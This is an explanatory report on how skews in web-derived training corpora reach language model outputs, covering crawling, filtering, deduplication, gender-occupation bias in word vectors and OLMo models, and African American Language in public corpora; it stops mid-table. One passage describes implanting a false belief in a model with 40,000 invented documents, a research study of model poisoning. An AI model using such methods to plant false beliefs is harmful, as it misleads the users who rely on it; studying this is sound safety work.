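# How bias in training data shapes what language models say, and what audits can detect

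## What a skewed corpus is and how its skew can reach a model

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. It learns to do this from a pretraining corpus, a body of text that often runs to trillions of tokens and comes mostly from the web. No such corpus is a representative sample of humanity, because some people write far more than others, a few languages dominate the web, and its engineers discard most of the text they collect. Researchers on training-data bias study which of these imbalances appear in a model's answers and how they got there.

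A corpus can be skewed in representation, meaning the authors, languages, places and groups behind the text, or in viewpoint, meaning what those authors write. Either skew can occur without the other. A corpus could draw evenly on every region of the world and still hold nine articles in favour of a policy for each one against it, while the newspapers of a single city might cover the same policy even-handedly.

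Any claim of skew also needs a baseline. English is heavily overrepresented in a typical corpus relative to the world's population, but much less so relative to the web. On a factual question, the right baseline may be expert opinion, because a corpus in which half the pages doubt a well-established result could match what the public thinks and still be far from what experts think. Whether a skew is unfair is a separate judgement. An English-only corpus may be sensible for an English-only product, and a corpus that matches the web exactly may serve some users poorly.

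### From the web to a corpus

Most publicly documented corpora begin with Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied parts of the web since 2008 and gives the copies away. More than 80 per cent of the tokens for GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT, came from this archive, according to Baack (2024) in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*. The archive is a sample of the web. By Common Crawl's account, each crawl covers about three billion pages, and the crawler sets its priorities by harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely the rest of the web links to a site. A site usually scores 1 for every site that links to it directly, 1/2 for every site two links away, 1/3 for every site three links away, and so on. In *URL seeds?*, an exchange on Common Crawl's mailing list, Allison and Nagel (2024) describe the result as a stratified sample in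 which a domain's rank determines how many of its pages the crawler takes.

Common Crawl collects many pages from well-connected sites and few or none from obscure ones. Some sites, including the New York Times and Facebook, add to the skew by blocking its crawler. Geography also contributes, because Common Crawl's infrastructure is in the United States and multilingual sites tend to send it their English version, as Baack notes.

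Web pages arrive as HTML, code full of menus and layout instructions, and a program called an extractor has to pull out the readable text. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three common extractors over the same pages and then applied the same filtering steps. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one extractor, only 39 per cent passed with more than one. Scores on standard language tests hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would not notice that the corpus had changed. But the choice of extractor clearly affected performance on tables, which one of the three, jusText, generally deletes. A model trained on jusText's output scored 1.6 on a test of questions about tables, against 11.9 for a model trained on the output of another extractor, resiliparse.

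Filtering comes next, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually full counts for it. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data along with the models. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules against spam, adult content, odd lengths and repetition, and a language classifier that kept only English, cut these to 38.8 billion.

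Such neutral-looking rules remove more pages from some groups of sites than from others. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves and tested ten published filters on them. One widely used set of rules removed 47 per cent of pages from a group of sites marked by the words "fashion" and "women", and 19 per cent from a group marked by "law" and "legal". Removal rates varied less by world region, from 26 per cent for Northern Europe to 31 per cent for Eastern Asia.

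Deduplication changes how often a statement occurs in a corpus. A press release on a thousand websites counts a thousand times before deduplication and once afterwards, unless the copies differ too much in wording to be matched. Deduplication shrank Olmo 3's web collection to 9.7 billion documents.

Many developers also apply a quality filter, often a classifier that scores each page by how closely it resembles examples of text they consider good. The scores therefore depend heavily on the choice of examples. The Olmo 3 team's examples included chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum that explains things simply. Other developers use Wikipedia, books and news. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) showed that one such filter gave higher scores to authors from urban areas with more education and more expensive homes. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*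 (2026), rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia was enough to raise its "educational" score.

In the last step, mixing, developers decide how much of each source and topic goes into training. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels and trained many tiny models on different blends. They used the results to predict which blend of topics would produce the best scores on tests heavy in mathematics, code and question answering. That blend gave science and software much more weight than they have on the web, and the pages rated highest for quality could appear up to seven times. About one in eighty web documents from the original collection reached the final mix. An auditor who samples the raw crawl is therefore examining rather different text from what the model was trained on.

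### Why frequent patterns become likely outputs

During pretraining the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, its billions of internal numbers, to lower the cross-entropy loss: the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. Suppose that in some corpus a certain phrase precedes "he" 80 times and "she" 20 times. If the model gives "he" the probability q and "she" 1 − q, its average loss on that phrase is

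−0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.8. The model does best by copying the proportion. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe pretraining in these terms, as the fitting of a model to the distribution of its training text. There is evidence of this in real models. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), the predictions of two open models about which tense goes with which year lay closer to counts from their own training text than to random baselines.

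The skew in a model's output also depends on how a developer draws text from it. If the model gives "he" a probability of about 80 per cent, random sampling returns it at about that rate, but a program that always picks the most likely token returns it every time. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) shows that no deterministic rule of this sort can reproduce a varied distribution.

Kalai and colleagues give a lower bound on base models' errors about arbitrary facts. For example, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in a corpus occur exactly once, we should expect a base model to invent at least 20 per cent of birthdays. A model is therefore more likely to make up details about places or groups that its corpus rarely mentions.

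How often something appears in the training text only partly predicts what a model learns. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) tracked how often pairs of words had occurred together in a model's multilingual training text, and the counts explained only 8.7 per cent of the variation in when the model first translated each pair correctly. Consistency matters too. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) points out that if half the documents give the right answer and the other half are spread evenly over N wrong ones, a model that copies frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/N. By the same arithmetic, such a model would give a message repeated in one form by 30 per cent of documents a higher probability than any of ten alternatives that split the other 70 per cent evenly, since each would get only 7 per cent.

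### The stages of training

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave as an assistant. Many developers add midtraining, a shorter late stage on selected text. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining and then 100 billion in midtraining, where much of the text was exercises written by other models. The team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in midtraining, so even the Olmo 3 base model has had some training in acting as an assistant. Continued pretraining means resuming next-token prediction on an existing model with new text, and researchers often use it to see how a particular body of text changes a model.

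Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example replies. In preference optimisation, a person or another model marks the better of two replies, and training raises the probability of that reply relative to the other. Developers of recent models often add reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that pass a check, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct.

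Any of these stages can add, reverse or hide a skew. People who rank replies use their own judgement. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that managers and clients often choose which values take priority. An assistant's political lean may not come from the pretraining corpus at all.

Training can update every weight or only a small add-on. The usual add-on is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA adapter of rank 16 adjusts 131,072, less than 1 per cent as many. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train a 70-billion-weight model on 40,000 invented documents supporting one false claim,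 along with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and the model often adopted the claim. These documents were concentrated in a short round of training on a finished model, and the same claim might have much less effect if it were spread thinly through trillions of tokens.

### Belief, direct bias and indirect bias

Researchers can usefully say that a model "believes" something when it consistently asserts, prefers or assumes it across differently worded prompts. This behavioural sense of the word implies nothing about inner states. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether the word is justified. They asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three domains, for example whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, and tried to predict some answers from a single number inferred from the others. The predictions ordered answers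 correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time for highly capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones.

Those cases had definite answers, but models' answers to political questions are less stable. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), swapping one contested term for another shifted the stance models expressed and sometimes reversed it, so a single reply is poor evidence of a belief. Slocum and colleagues test belief more strictly by asking whether a model also uses a claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements. In their tests, implanted claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity, were brittle.

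The terms direct and indirect bias come from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), a study of word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The study adapted the terms from earlier work on discrimination by classifiers, in which direct discrimination uses a trait such as gender or race itself, and indirect discrimination uses something that correlates with it. In the embeddings, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because "receptionist" and "softball" both had female associations, though neither word refers to gender.

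This report extends the terms "direct bias" and "indirect bias" to a whole corpus as a working definition, though usage varies. Direct bias is a skew in the text about the subject someone later asks the model about, such as a surplus of articles in favour of a policy. Indirect bias reaches the model through a filter, copied text, correlated words, or text that another model wrote. The difference between them is one of degree. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), two language models rated, on a seven-point scale, how easily one could infer the underlying belief from each training sentence. Even the less revealing half of the sentences averaged between 2.2 and 3.2.

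### Five kinds of evidence

Researchers use five methods to link training corpora to model behaviour, and some establish cause better than others. Corpus audits are the weakest at this, because counting, classifying or searching the training documents shows what the text contains but not what the model learned from it.

Even the counting is hard when a category is rare. Auditors usually rely on a classifier with a known precision (the share of flagged documents that truly belong to the category) and recall (the share of documents in the category that the classifier flags). It follows that

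true share = flagged share × precision ÷ recall.

Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 documents, or 1 per cent, of a hypothetical corpus of one million. If its precision is 8 per cent and its recall is 80 per cent, the true share is 1% × 0.08 ÷ 0.80 = 0.1%, a tenth of the raw figure. A classifier does not have to be bad to overestimate the share this much. This one wrongly flags fewer than one in a hundred of the 999,000 other documents, but that still produces 9,200 false positives.

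Precision and recall are themselves hard to estimate. If 8 of 100 hand-checked flags are correct, precision could be anywhere from about 4 to 15 per cent, which puts the true share between 0.05 and 0.19 per cent. To estimate recall, auditors must look for the 200 documents that the classifier missed among 990,000 unflagged ones, and a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none of them.

An output audit asks the finished model questions and records its answers. It works on closed models and measures what users actually see, but it cannot separate the effect of the corpus from that of post-training or the question's wording. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to official and reworded versions of 62 political statements, and found correlations between 0.79 and 0.97. These are values of Pearson's r, which runs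 from −1 to 1 and measures how close the relationship between two lists of numbers is to a straight line. A constant gap between the lists does not affect r, so it can equal 1 even if every answer on one list is two points to the right of the matching answer on the other. Despite the high correlations, the rewording substantially changed some models' political placement.

Memorisation probes test whether a model responds differently to text from its training data than to comparable text not in that data, for instance by completing it word for word. A positive result is good evidence that the corpus contained the text or a copy of it, but not that the text changed the model's answers on anything else. A negative result does not rule out such a change, because a document can shift a model's tendencies even if the model never reproduces its wording. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared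 training sentences with newer ones and found that models were no more consistent across rewordings of the training sentences. This is evidence against rote recall, but the sentences may still have had a subtler influence.

Data attribution traces a particular output back to the documents that may have contributed to it, either by matching passages or by estimating how the output would change if a document had carried less weight in training. Unlike an output audit, it identifies specific documents, but it requires the training data, which Ettinger and colleagues publish and leading companies increasingly keep private. A matching passage may also be one source among thousands. The estimates are approximate, and the sure way to find out what effect a document had is to retrain the model without it.

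In controlled training experiments, researchers train models that differ in one part of their data and attribute any difference in behaviour to that part. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) tested verbs that take a recipient, as in "send a letter to her" and "send her a letter". For ten verbs, the experimenters tripled the frequency of the "to her" form in the fine-tuning data of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The model's preference for that form rose by 0.73 on the paper's scale, while its preference for ten control verbs with balanced data moved by 0.03. Tripling the frequency of the other form moved the preference only 0.29 the other way. Frequency therefore caused the shift, but the size of the shift was not simply proportional to it.

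This version of GPT-2 has 124 million weights, and a result from it may not carry over to a model a thousand times larger. Repeating the experiment on large models is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the computing for training their 32-billion-weight model cost about $2.75 million, and a controlled comparison requires training at least two models.

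## Gender and occupations, from word vectors to language models

Researchers have studied the link between gender and occupation for longer than almost any other skew in language models. Gender is easy to count in English because "he" and "she" mark it, and labour statistics provide a baseline. Researchers began with word vectors, which are simpler than language models, and moved on to models with public training data, where they can compare counts in the corpus with the model's output.

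### The gender direction

A program such as word2vec produces word vectors, also called word embeddings, by starting with random numbers for each word and adjusting them until they help to predict which words occur near each other. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "doctor" and "surgeon", end up with similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, the cosine equals the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

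Differences between vectors also carry meaning. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the same arithmetic, applied to vectors trained on Google News, paired "man" with "computer programmer" and "woman" with "homemaker". They generated 150 word pairs by analogy with "she" and "he" and showed each pair to ten American crowd-workers. For 29 of the pairs, such as "sewing" and "carpentry", at least half of the ten workers saw a gender stereotype.

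A single pair of words is a noisy guide to gender, since "man" is also a verb and an exclamation. The team therefore took the differences within ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "her" and "his", and "Mary" and "John", and looked for the direction along which these differences varied most. One direction accounted for far more of the variation than any other, and they called it the gender direction, g. They defined the direct bias of a set of vectors as the average strength of the link between g and a list N of words that ought to be neutral:

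DirectBias = (1/|N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|^c, summed over the words w in N.

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 1, a word counts in proportion to its lean, and at c = 0, a word with any lean counts in full.

Suppose word vectors had only two numbers and the first measured gender, so that g = (1, 0). Let "receptionist" be (0.6, 0.8), "engineer" (−0.28, 0.96) and "clerk" (0, 1). Their cosines with g are 0.6, −0.28 and 0. With c = 1, the direct bias is the mean of their absolute values, (0.6 + 0.28 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.29. Without the absolute values, a lean towards women would offset a lean towards men.

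Direct bias was 0.08 for 327 occupations in the Google News vectors, while random directions in 300 dimensions would give about 0.046. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the 0.08 as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component, but this average alone is weak evidence. The order of the occupations is more convincing because it had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd-workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was, and of 0.81 with the order in vectors that a different program had learned from web pages.

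Indirect bias is the part of the similarity between two neutral words that comes from gender. To calculate it, one removes each word's gender component, rescales what is left to length 1, and checks how much the similarity has changed:

β(w, v) = [w·v − (w⊥·v⊥) ÷ (‖w⊥‖ ‖v⊥‖)] ÷ (w·v),

where w⊥ is the vector w without its component along g. The example now needs a third number. With only two, a single number would remain after the removal of gender, and any two words would point in exactly the same or exactly opposite directions. Let "receptionist" be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "softball" (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). Their similarity is 0.36 + 0.384 = 0.744. Without gender, the remainders rescale to (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which have a similarity of 0.6. So β = (0.744 − 0.6) ÷ 0.744, and gender accounts for about 19 per cent of the similarity.

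In the real vectors, β was 67 per cent for "receptionist" and "softball", and 35 per cent for "waitress" and "softball". It was −1 per cent for "pitcher" and "softball", because pitchers play softball. β can be negative, so it is not strictly a share.

Word vectors can also avoid an error that comes from simply counting phrases. Writers tend to mention what is unusual, so "male nurse" appears several times more often than "female nurse", and an auditor who counted only those phrases would conclude that nursing is a male occupation. The vector for "nurse" is closer to the female words than to the male ones, because it depends on all the words that occur around "nurse".

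### Finding the source and removing the direction

*Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-like Biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) adapted the Implicit Association Test to word vectors. The test measures how quickly people pair one category with another, such as flowers with pleasant words, and the paper replaced reaction times with differences in cosine similarity. Vectors trained on Common Crawl reproduced well-known results from human subjects, some harmless, such as a preference for flowers over insects, and some not, such as a more pleasant association for European American names than for African American ones. How strongly the vectors associated an occupation with women correlated at 0.90 with women's share of that occupation in the United States. A skew of this kind reflects the labour market fairly accurately, and whether it counts as a bias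 depends on the baseline it is compared with.

In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2019), Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues looked for the training documents responsible for the bias. They estimated how removing each document from the corpus would change the score on Caliskan's test, an approach related to the gradient-based data attribution that researchers now use on language models. When they removed the documents with the largest estimated effects and retrained the vectors, the score changed much as they had predicted. This is strong evidence that those documents affected the score, and the experiment was feasible because retraining word vectors takes little compute. The evidence covers only one test, though, and removing the same documents might have little effect on a different measure of gender bias.

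Bolukbasi and colleagues had tried to correct the finished vectors instead. Their method sets the gender component of every neutral word to zero and then makes both words in each gendered pair, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", equally distant from every neutral word, so direct bias is zero by construction. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, also from 2019, Gonen and Goldberg showed that much of the bias remained. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards women and the 500 that had leaned most towards men, and used a clustering program to sort the corrected vectors into two groups without any information about gender. The groups matched the words' original leanings 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent before the correction. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "hairdresser". An audit that measured only direct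 bias would have found none in these vectors.

Models may store gender in more than one place. *Taking a Step Back* (Van der Wal, 2026) describes a small language model of an older type, trained on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. A single number in each word's vector could distinguish male from female words with about 90 per cent accuracy. That number mainly marked female words, while the information about male words was spread across all the other numbers. Correcting only that number would therefore mostly affect female words and could introduce a new imbalance.

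Researchers still use the gender direction. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) computes one in each of four open language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and measures how far mentioning an occupation shifts the model's representation of a person's first name along it.

### Counting occupations in an open corpus

The Allen Institute for AI published the training text of its first OLMo model, a predecessor of Olmo 3, as a corpus called Dolma. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) used Dolma to compare counts of gendered words in the training text directly with the model's outputs. They sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted male and female words in the sentences that named the occupation. They then gave the 7-billion-weight base model 23 unfinished sentences about each occupation, such as one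 beginning "On a typical day", and generated 50 continuations of each sentence under each of four sampling settings. They also tested two assistants built on the same model: SFT, which had undergone supervised fine-tuning, and Instruct, which had undergone preference optimisation as well. Together, the three models produced more than three million texts.

In the corpus, only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, led by "homemaker" at 84.8 per cent. The base model's outputs correlated strongly with these counts but included even fewer women. Both assistants wrote about women much more often. The table shows women's share of the outputs minus their share in the corpus, in percentage points.

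| Occupations | Base model | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Computing and mathematics | −5.7 | +18.5 | +46.6 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |

In architecture and engineering, women's share is about 19 per cent in the corpus, 12 per cent in the base model's outputs and 70 per cent in Instruct's. In construction, the rise from the base model to Instruct was only a fifth as large. Post-training raised the number of women overall, but traditionally male manual jobs stayed comparatively male.

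A single summary score can hide a reversal like this. Thaler and colleagues also measured how far each set of texts was, on average, from an even split between men and women. The corpus and Instruct both scored 0.25, although the corpus leaned towards men and Instruct towards women.

The fine-tuning data do not straightforwardly explain the reversal. In the SFT examples, 61 per cent of the gendered terms near occupations were male. The preference data for Instruct also leaned male, but less so in the preferred answers (an imbalance of 12.8 per cent) than in the rejected ones (20.4 per cent). Preference optimisation trains on the difference between the two, so a model can learn to move away from male words even when both sets contain more male words than female ones. Thaler and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not retrain the model to test it.

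A base model learns about occupations only from its training text, so its associations must come from that text. But the strong correlation for the base model does not show that the model relies on the particular sentence counts the researchers chose.

### When a model exaggerates its data

A model amplifies a bias when its output is more skewed than its training data. The best-known example comes from image labelling. In *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), Zhao, Wang and colleagues reported that women were 67 per cent of the people cooking in a set of training images, but the trained model labelled 84 per cent of the cooks in new images as women.

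A model can exaggerate a skew in its training data simply by choosing the most likely label for each image. Suppose 67% of cooks are women, both in the training data and in the images the model labels, and the model can identify the cook's gender in only half of those images. For the other half, the most likely label is always "woman". The model will therefore label 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 100% = 83.5% of the cooks as women.

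This explanation fits OLMo less well, because sampling from a language model does not always return the most likely word. The base model wrote about too few women under all four sampling settings, and the settings and prompts together explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in its outputs.

Some apparent amplification of bias comes from comparing prompts with training text that differs from them. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar argued this about image generators in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024). Captions in the training data often state a person's gender, while the prompts researchers use to test for bias leave it out. When they compared prompts with similar training captions, most of the amplification disappeared.

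The OLMo study may also have a mismatch in its measurements. Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words in single sentences of the corpus, but they classified whole responses from the model and discarded any that mentioned both genders. If they did not also exclude mixed sentences from the corpus, the two figures are not comparable. Suppose that every text contains three gendered words, each with a 70 per cent chance of being male. A word count gives 70 per cent male. Texts with only male words make up 0.7³ = 34.3 per cent, and texts with only female words 0.3³ = 2.7 per cent. After the mixed texts are discarded, 34.3 ÷ 37.0 = 93 per cent of the remaining texts are male. A much weaker effect of this kind could account for the base model's gaps of 6 or 7 points. It could not produce the female majority in Instruct's answers, though it could exaggerate it.

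### The same question on a newer model

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model through post-training. They gave each version a person's occupation and level of education and had it write a story about that person, so that the model had to choose the character's gender. Another language model classified the character's gender in each of 9,600 stories. In a check on stories whose prompts had specified a gender, its labels matched the prompt 90.5 per cent of the time.

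Unlike the first OLMo, the Olmo 3 base model already leaned towards women. In nearly all of the 84 occupations tested, it wrote about women more often than American labour statistics would suggest. This may reflect its midtraining data, which included instructions and text written by other models. Gadhia and colleagues counted gendered words only in the supervised fine-tuning data, so their study cannot show whether midtraining was the cause.

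The odds that a character was a woman rose with each stage of post-training. They were 2.31 times the base model's odds after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference optimisation and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If the base model wrote about a woman in half its stories about an occupation, odds 3.14 times as high would mean a woman in 76 per cent of them. Part of the first increase could come from the prompts, since the base model had to continue a first-person text while the later versions followed an instruction. But the later versions all received the same prompt, and the odds still rose by about a third between the first of them and the last. The final stage rewarded answers that a program could check, which have no obvious connection with gender.

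Counting gendered words in the fine-tuning data would not have predicted this. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7 per cent, and the data mentioned men more often than women for most of the 15 occupations in the main experiment. The team chose those occupations partly for how the base model had treated them, so they are not a representative sample, but they are enough to show that the model did not simply copy the proportions in its examples.

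The researchers also found that, when the prompt stated the character's gender, post-training made the stories about men considerably more varied in content. The stories about women became slightly more varied after supervised fine-tuning, but after the two later stages they were not significantly more varied than the base model's. Counting male and female characters would not reveal this difference.

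### Sentences without gendered words

If a model's preferences come from words that lean towards one gender, they should disappear when those words do. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, tested this on 28 language models. They began with the Pile, an open corpus on which several of the models had trained, and gave each word w a score:

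δ(w) = PMI(w, "she") − PMI(w, "he").

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur close together, here within a ten-word window, with how often they would by chance. It is the logarithm of p(w, g) ÷ [p(w) p(g)], where w is the word and g is the pronoun. A word with δ near zero is not especially associated with either pronoun.

The team picked 500 words with scores in a narrow range around zero, which includes "time" and "decision". ChatGPT wrote short sentences around each word, some with "she" and some with "he", and the team then switched the pronoun in each sentence to make a pair. They discarded pairs that sounded unnatural in either version. For the stricter tests, they also discarded pairs containing any word whose score exceeded a threshold. One remaining pair was "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". Six people checked samples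 and, on average, considered 97 per cent of the sentences neutral.

Belem and colleagues counted a model as neutral on a pair if it gave neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other, so the "she" version had to receive between 38 and 62 per cent of their combined probability. Across the tests, the models were neutral on only about 9 to 41 per cent of pairs. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. A stricter limit on gendered words changed the results for the shortest sentences by at most 1.33 percentage points.

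The study is good evidence that individual gendered words do not account for all of a model's preferences, but it does not show that the preferences are independent of the corpus, because δ leaves out how common the pronouns are. Suppose "he" occurs twice as often as "she" in a corpus, and "time" occurs near "he" 200 times and near "she" 100 times. Then δ is zero, but a model that copied the corpus's proportions would give "she" a probability of only one third and fail the neutrality test on every such sentence.

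A surplus of "he" could explain the results on WinoBias and Winogender, two older sets of sentences about occupations. On these, the larger models preferred the male version by more than 40 percentage points, even after the team removed sentences with strongly gendered words. But the surplus cannot explain the results on the new sentences, where some models favoured the female version and others the male. On the shortest new sentences, OLMo-7B favoured the female version by 48 points, while Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, favoured the male version by 52. Even models that shared training text diverged. Pythia 12B, trained on the Pile, favoured the female version by 21 points, while OPT 6.7B, trained partly on the Pile, favoured the male version by 51. Training Pythia on a deduplicated copy of the Pile raised its female preference to 49 points.

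In van der Wal's small language model, the gender lean of 54 occupations had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the share of men and women in those jobs in the United States. Counts of gendered words near the same occupations in the training text had a correlation of only 0.33 with those shares. The model was not trained on the labour statistics, so it had probably learned from patterns in the text that the counts missed. Van der Wal could not identify these patterns, but they may include combinations of words, since a sentence can suggest a man or a woman even if none of its words does so alone. An occupation can also be associated with a gender through intermediate words.

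### Different models, the same text

The design of a model also affects what it learns from a corpus. Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025), in *From n-gram to Attention*, trained 243 small models on Wikipedia. Of these, 81 were n-gram models, which predict the next word from counts of short word sequences, and 162 were transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models. They trained some models on Wikipedia alone and others on Wikipedia plus up to 1,000 stereotyped sentences, which made up at most 0.07 per cent of the training text.

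They tested the models on CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, so 0.5 is neutral. The pairs cover nine kinds of bias, including gender.

The added sentences raised the n-gram models' scores by about 1 per cent at most. In a group of small transformers, the average score rose from 0.433 to 0.524, moving from a slight preference for the less stereotyped sentence to a slight preference for the more stereotyped one. But when Kabir and colleagues repeated the test with somewhat larger transformers, of 12 to 14 million weights, the average fell from 0.513 to 0.491. The biggest Olmo 3 has about two thousand times as many weights as these larger models, so it is hard to say how a commercial model would respond.

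A larger effect came from a more mundane design choice, the rule an n-gram model uses to give some probability to sequences it has never seen. With six-word sequences, models trained on the same Wikipedia text scored 0.26 under one common rule and 0.49 under another. An auditor who saw only the first model's output might conclude that its corpus was full of anti-stereotypes, when the rule was the cause of the score.

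### Can word distributions separate facts from stereotypes?

Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that harmful bias is unavoidable as long as models learn only from the distribution of words. He considers three statements that are statistically true of nurses in the United States: they are healthcare workers, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The healthcare statement is true by definition. The one about blue clothing happens to be true, and nobody objects to using it. The one about dresses also happens to be true, but it would be wrong to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. According to Resnik, a model has no basis for telling these cases apart because it learns all three as patterns of words occurring together.

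Resnik does not expect post-training to solve the problem. The people who judge a model's replies have their own biases, and norms change. Standard methods also penalise a model for moving too far from its pretrained version, because it would otherwise lose useful abilities. He compares post-training to squeezing a balloon, which pushes the bulge somewhere else.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a simple boundary in their word vectors separated words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", from words that are not, including stereotyped occupations such as "nurse". The vectors came only from word distributions, so the claim that models have no basis for this distinction is too strong. Resnik is right that a model's ability to describe a distinction does not prove that its internal representations reflect it, but this boundary is in the representations themselves. A plausible reason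 for the boundary is that people write about male nurses but hardly ever about male queens.

A narrower version of the argument still holds. Bolukbasi and colleagues needed labelled examples to find the boundary between definitions and associations, and that boundary does not show which inferences are acceptable. Blue uniforms and formal dresses are both associations, but a social norm about which facts people may use to judge a stranger distinguishes them. A model can learn to repeat what its corpus says about such norms, but the cross-entropy loss rewards accurate prediction whether or not the prediction relies on a stereotype.

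The evidence on post-training is mixed. Construction workers remained comparatively male in Instruct's answers, and corrected word vectors still clustered by gender, as one would expect if the original associations were hard to remove. But women made up about 19 per cent of engineers in the corpus and about 70 per cent in Instruct's answers, so pretraining does not settle the size of a skew or even its direction. Resnik could reply that the bias had moved rather than disappeared, but if persistent and reversed skews both support Resnik's argument, it gives little guidance about what any particular model will do.

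Resnik's conclusion also depends on the assumption that developers train general-purpose models on an enormous and largely unselected sample of human text. He accepts that bias might not be inevitable if they chose the text differently. Some developers already select heavily, but the Olmo 3 team, for example, did so to raise test scores, not to change how the text portrays women and men.

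## African American Language in twelve web corpora

When developers select text to raise test scores, they also change whose English a model learns from. African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English spoken by many African Americans, though not all, and by some other people. Other researchers call it African American English or African American Vernacular English. It has its own consistent grammar. Speakers use "be" for habits, as in "he be driving", and can leave out "is", as in "he at home". In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured how much AAL 12 public, mostly English corpora contained and asked native speakers how authentic a sample of it was.

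### Counting the documents

Deas and colleagues used a classifier that Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor published in 2016. The classifier learned which words were typical of African American, Hispanic, white and other users by matching the locations of 60 million tweets to census figures on race and ethnicity. It gives any new text a probability for each of these four categories. Deas's team counted a document as AAL if the African American category had the highest probability, which can be little more than 0.25.

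They also ran CGEdit, a program that detects 17 grammatical constructions, including the habitual "be". It is reliable enough to show how common a construction is across a large collection, but not to classify a single document.

Finally, three native speakers of AAL trained in linguistics or computational linguistics rated 1,054 texts from C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from the April 2019 Common Crawl. They judged whether a human had written each text and whether it contained features of AAL. For texts that met both criteria, they also judged whether the writer was a native speaker, whether the text reinforced stereotypes, and whether it would be appropriate for a language model to generate.

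The table shows the share of documents that the classifier flagged in some of the corpora.

| Corpus | Documents | Flagged as AAL |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 20.8 billion (176 million sampled) | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 0.12% |
| C4 before its blocklist | 395 million | 0.11% |
| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 48.6 billion (38 million sampled) | 0.03% |
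| RedPajama | 968 million | 0.007% |
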